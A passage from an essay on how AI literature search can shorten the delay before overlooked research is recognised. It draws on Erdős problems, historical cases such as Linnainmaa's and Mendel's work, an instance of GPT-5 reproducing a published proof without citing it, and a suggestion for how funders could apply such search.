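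OpenAI was more careful later. When it claimed in May 2026 to have solved an 80-year-old problem, it published supporting remarks from mathematicians, including Bloom, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

#### What this means for recognition delay

The search did end some very long recognition delays, such as the 64 years that Pommerenke's solution had been in print. By February 2026, AI tools had helped mark about 100 problems on Bloom's site as solved, mostly by finding existing work. But most of these results were minor, and people had overlooked them partly because little depended on them. Howlett notes that solving one of the more obscure problems is rarely worth a journal article.

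Solutions to Erdős's problems are also unusually easy to search for, because each problem is a precise question and a mathematician can check whether an old proof answers it. A precise question would have helped in some of the earlier cases. In 1975, a neural network researcher could have asked for a fast way to calculate how every weight affects the error, and a good search might have found Linnainmaa's thesis on rounding errors. In 2019, an interpretability researcher could have asked how to separate overlapping patterns when only a few are active, and found sparse dictionary learning four years sooner.

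Few biologists in the 1860s were asking the question Mendel had answered, so they would have had no reason to search for the answer. A search also wouldn't have convinced the pharmacologists who rejected Ahlquist's theory, because they already knew about it. Even researchers who find a paper sooner may still lack the computers, data or other discoveries that its idea needs.

AI can also present an idea without its source. Two computer scientists asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years, and it gave them a proof of half the answer. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof almost three years earlier. When someone asked again, GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper. If this happens often, an idea could become widely used while the paper that introduced it has almost no citations.

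A funder could use AI search now by asking researchers to list the specific problems holding them up and paying someone to check old papers from other fields for solutions. This would cost far less than funding a million neglected papers in the hope that a few hundred eventually gain recognition. In mathematics, an expert can often confirm a match by reading the proof, but alignment researchers may have to build and test the method before they know whether the old idea helps.
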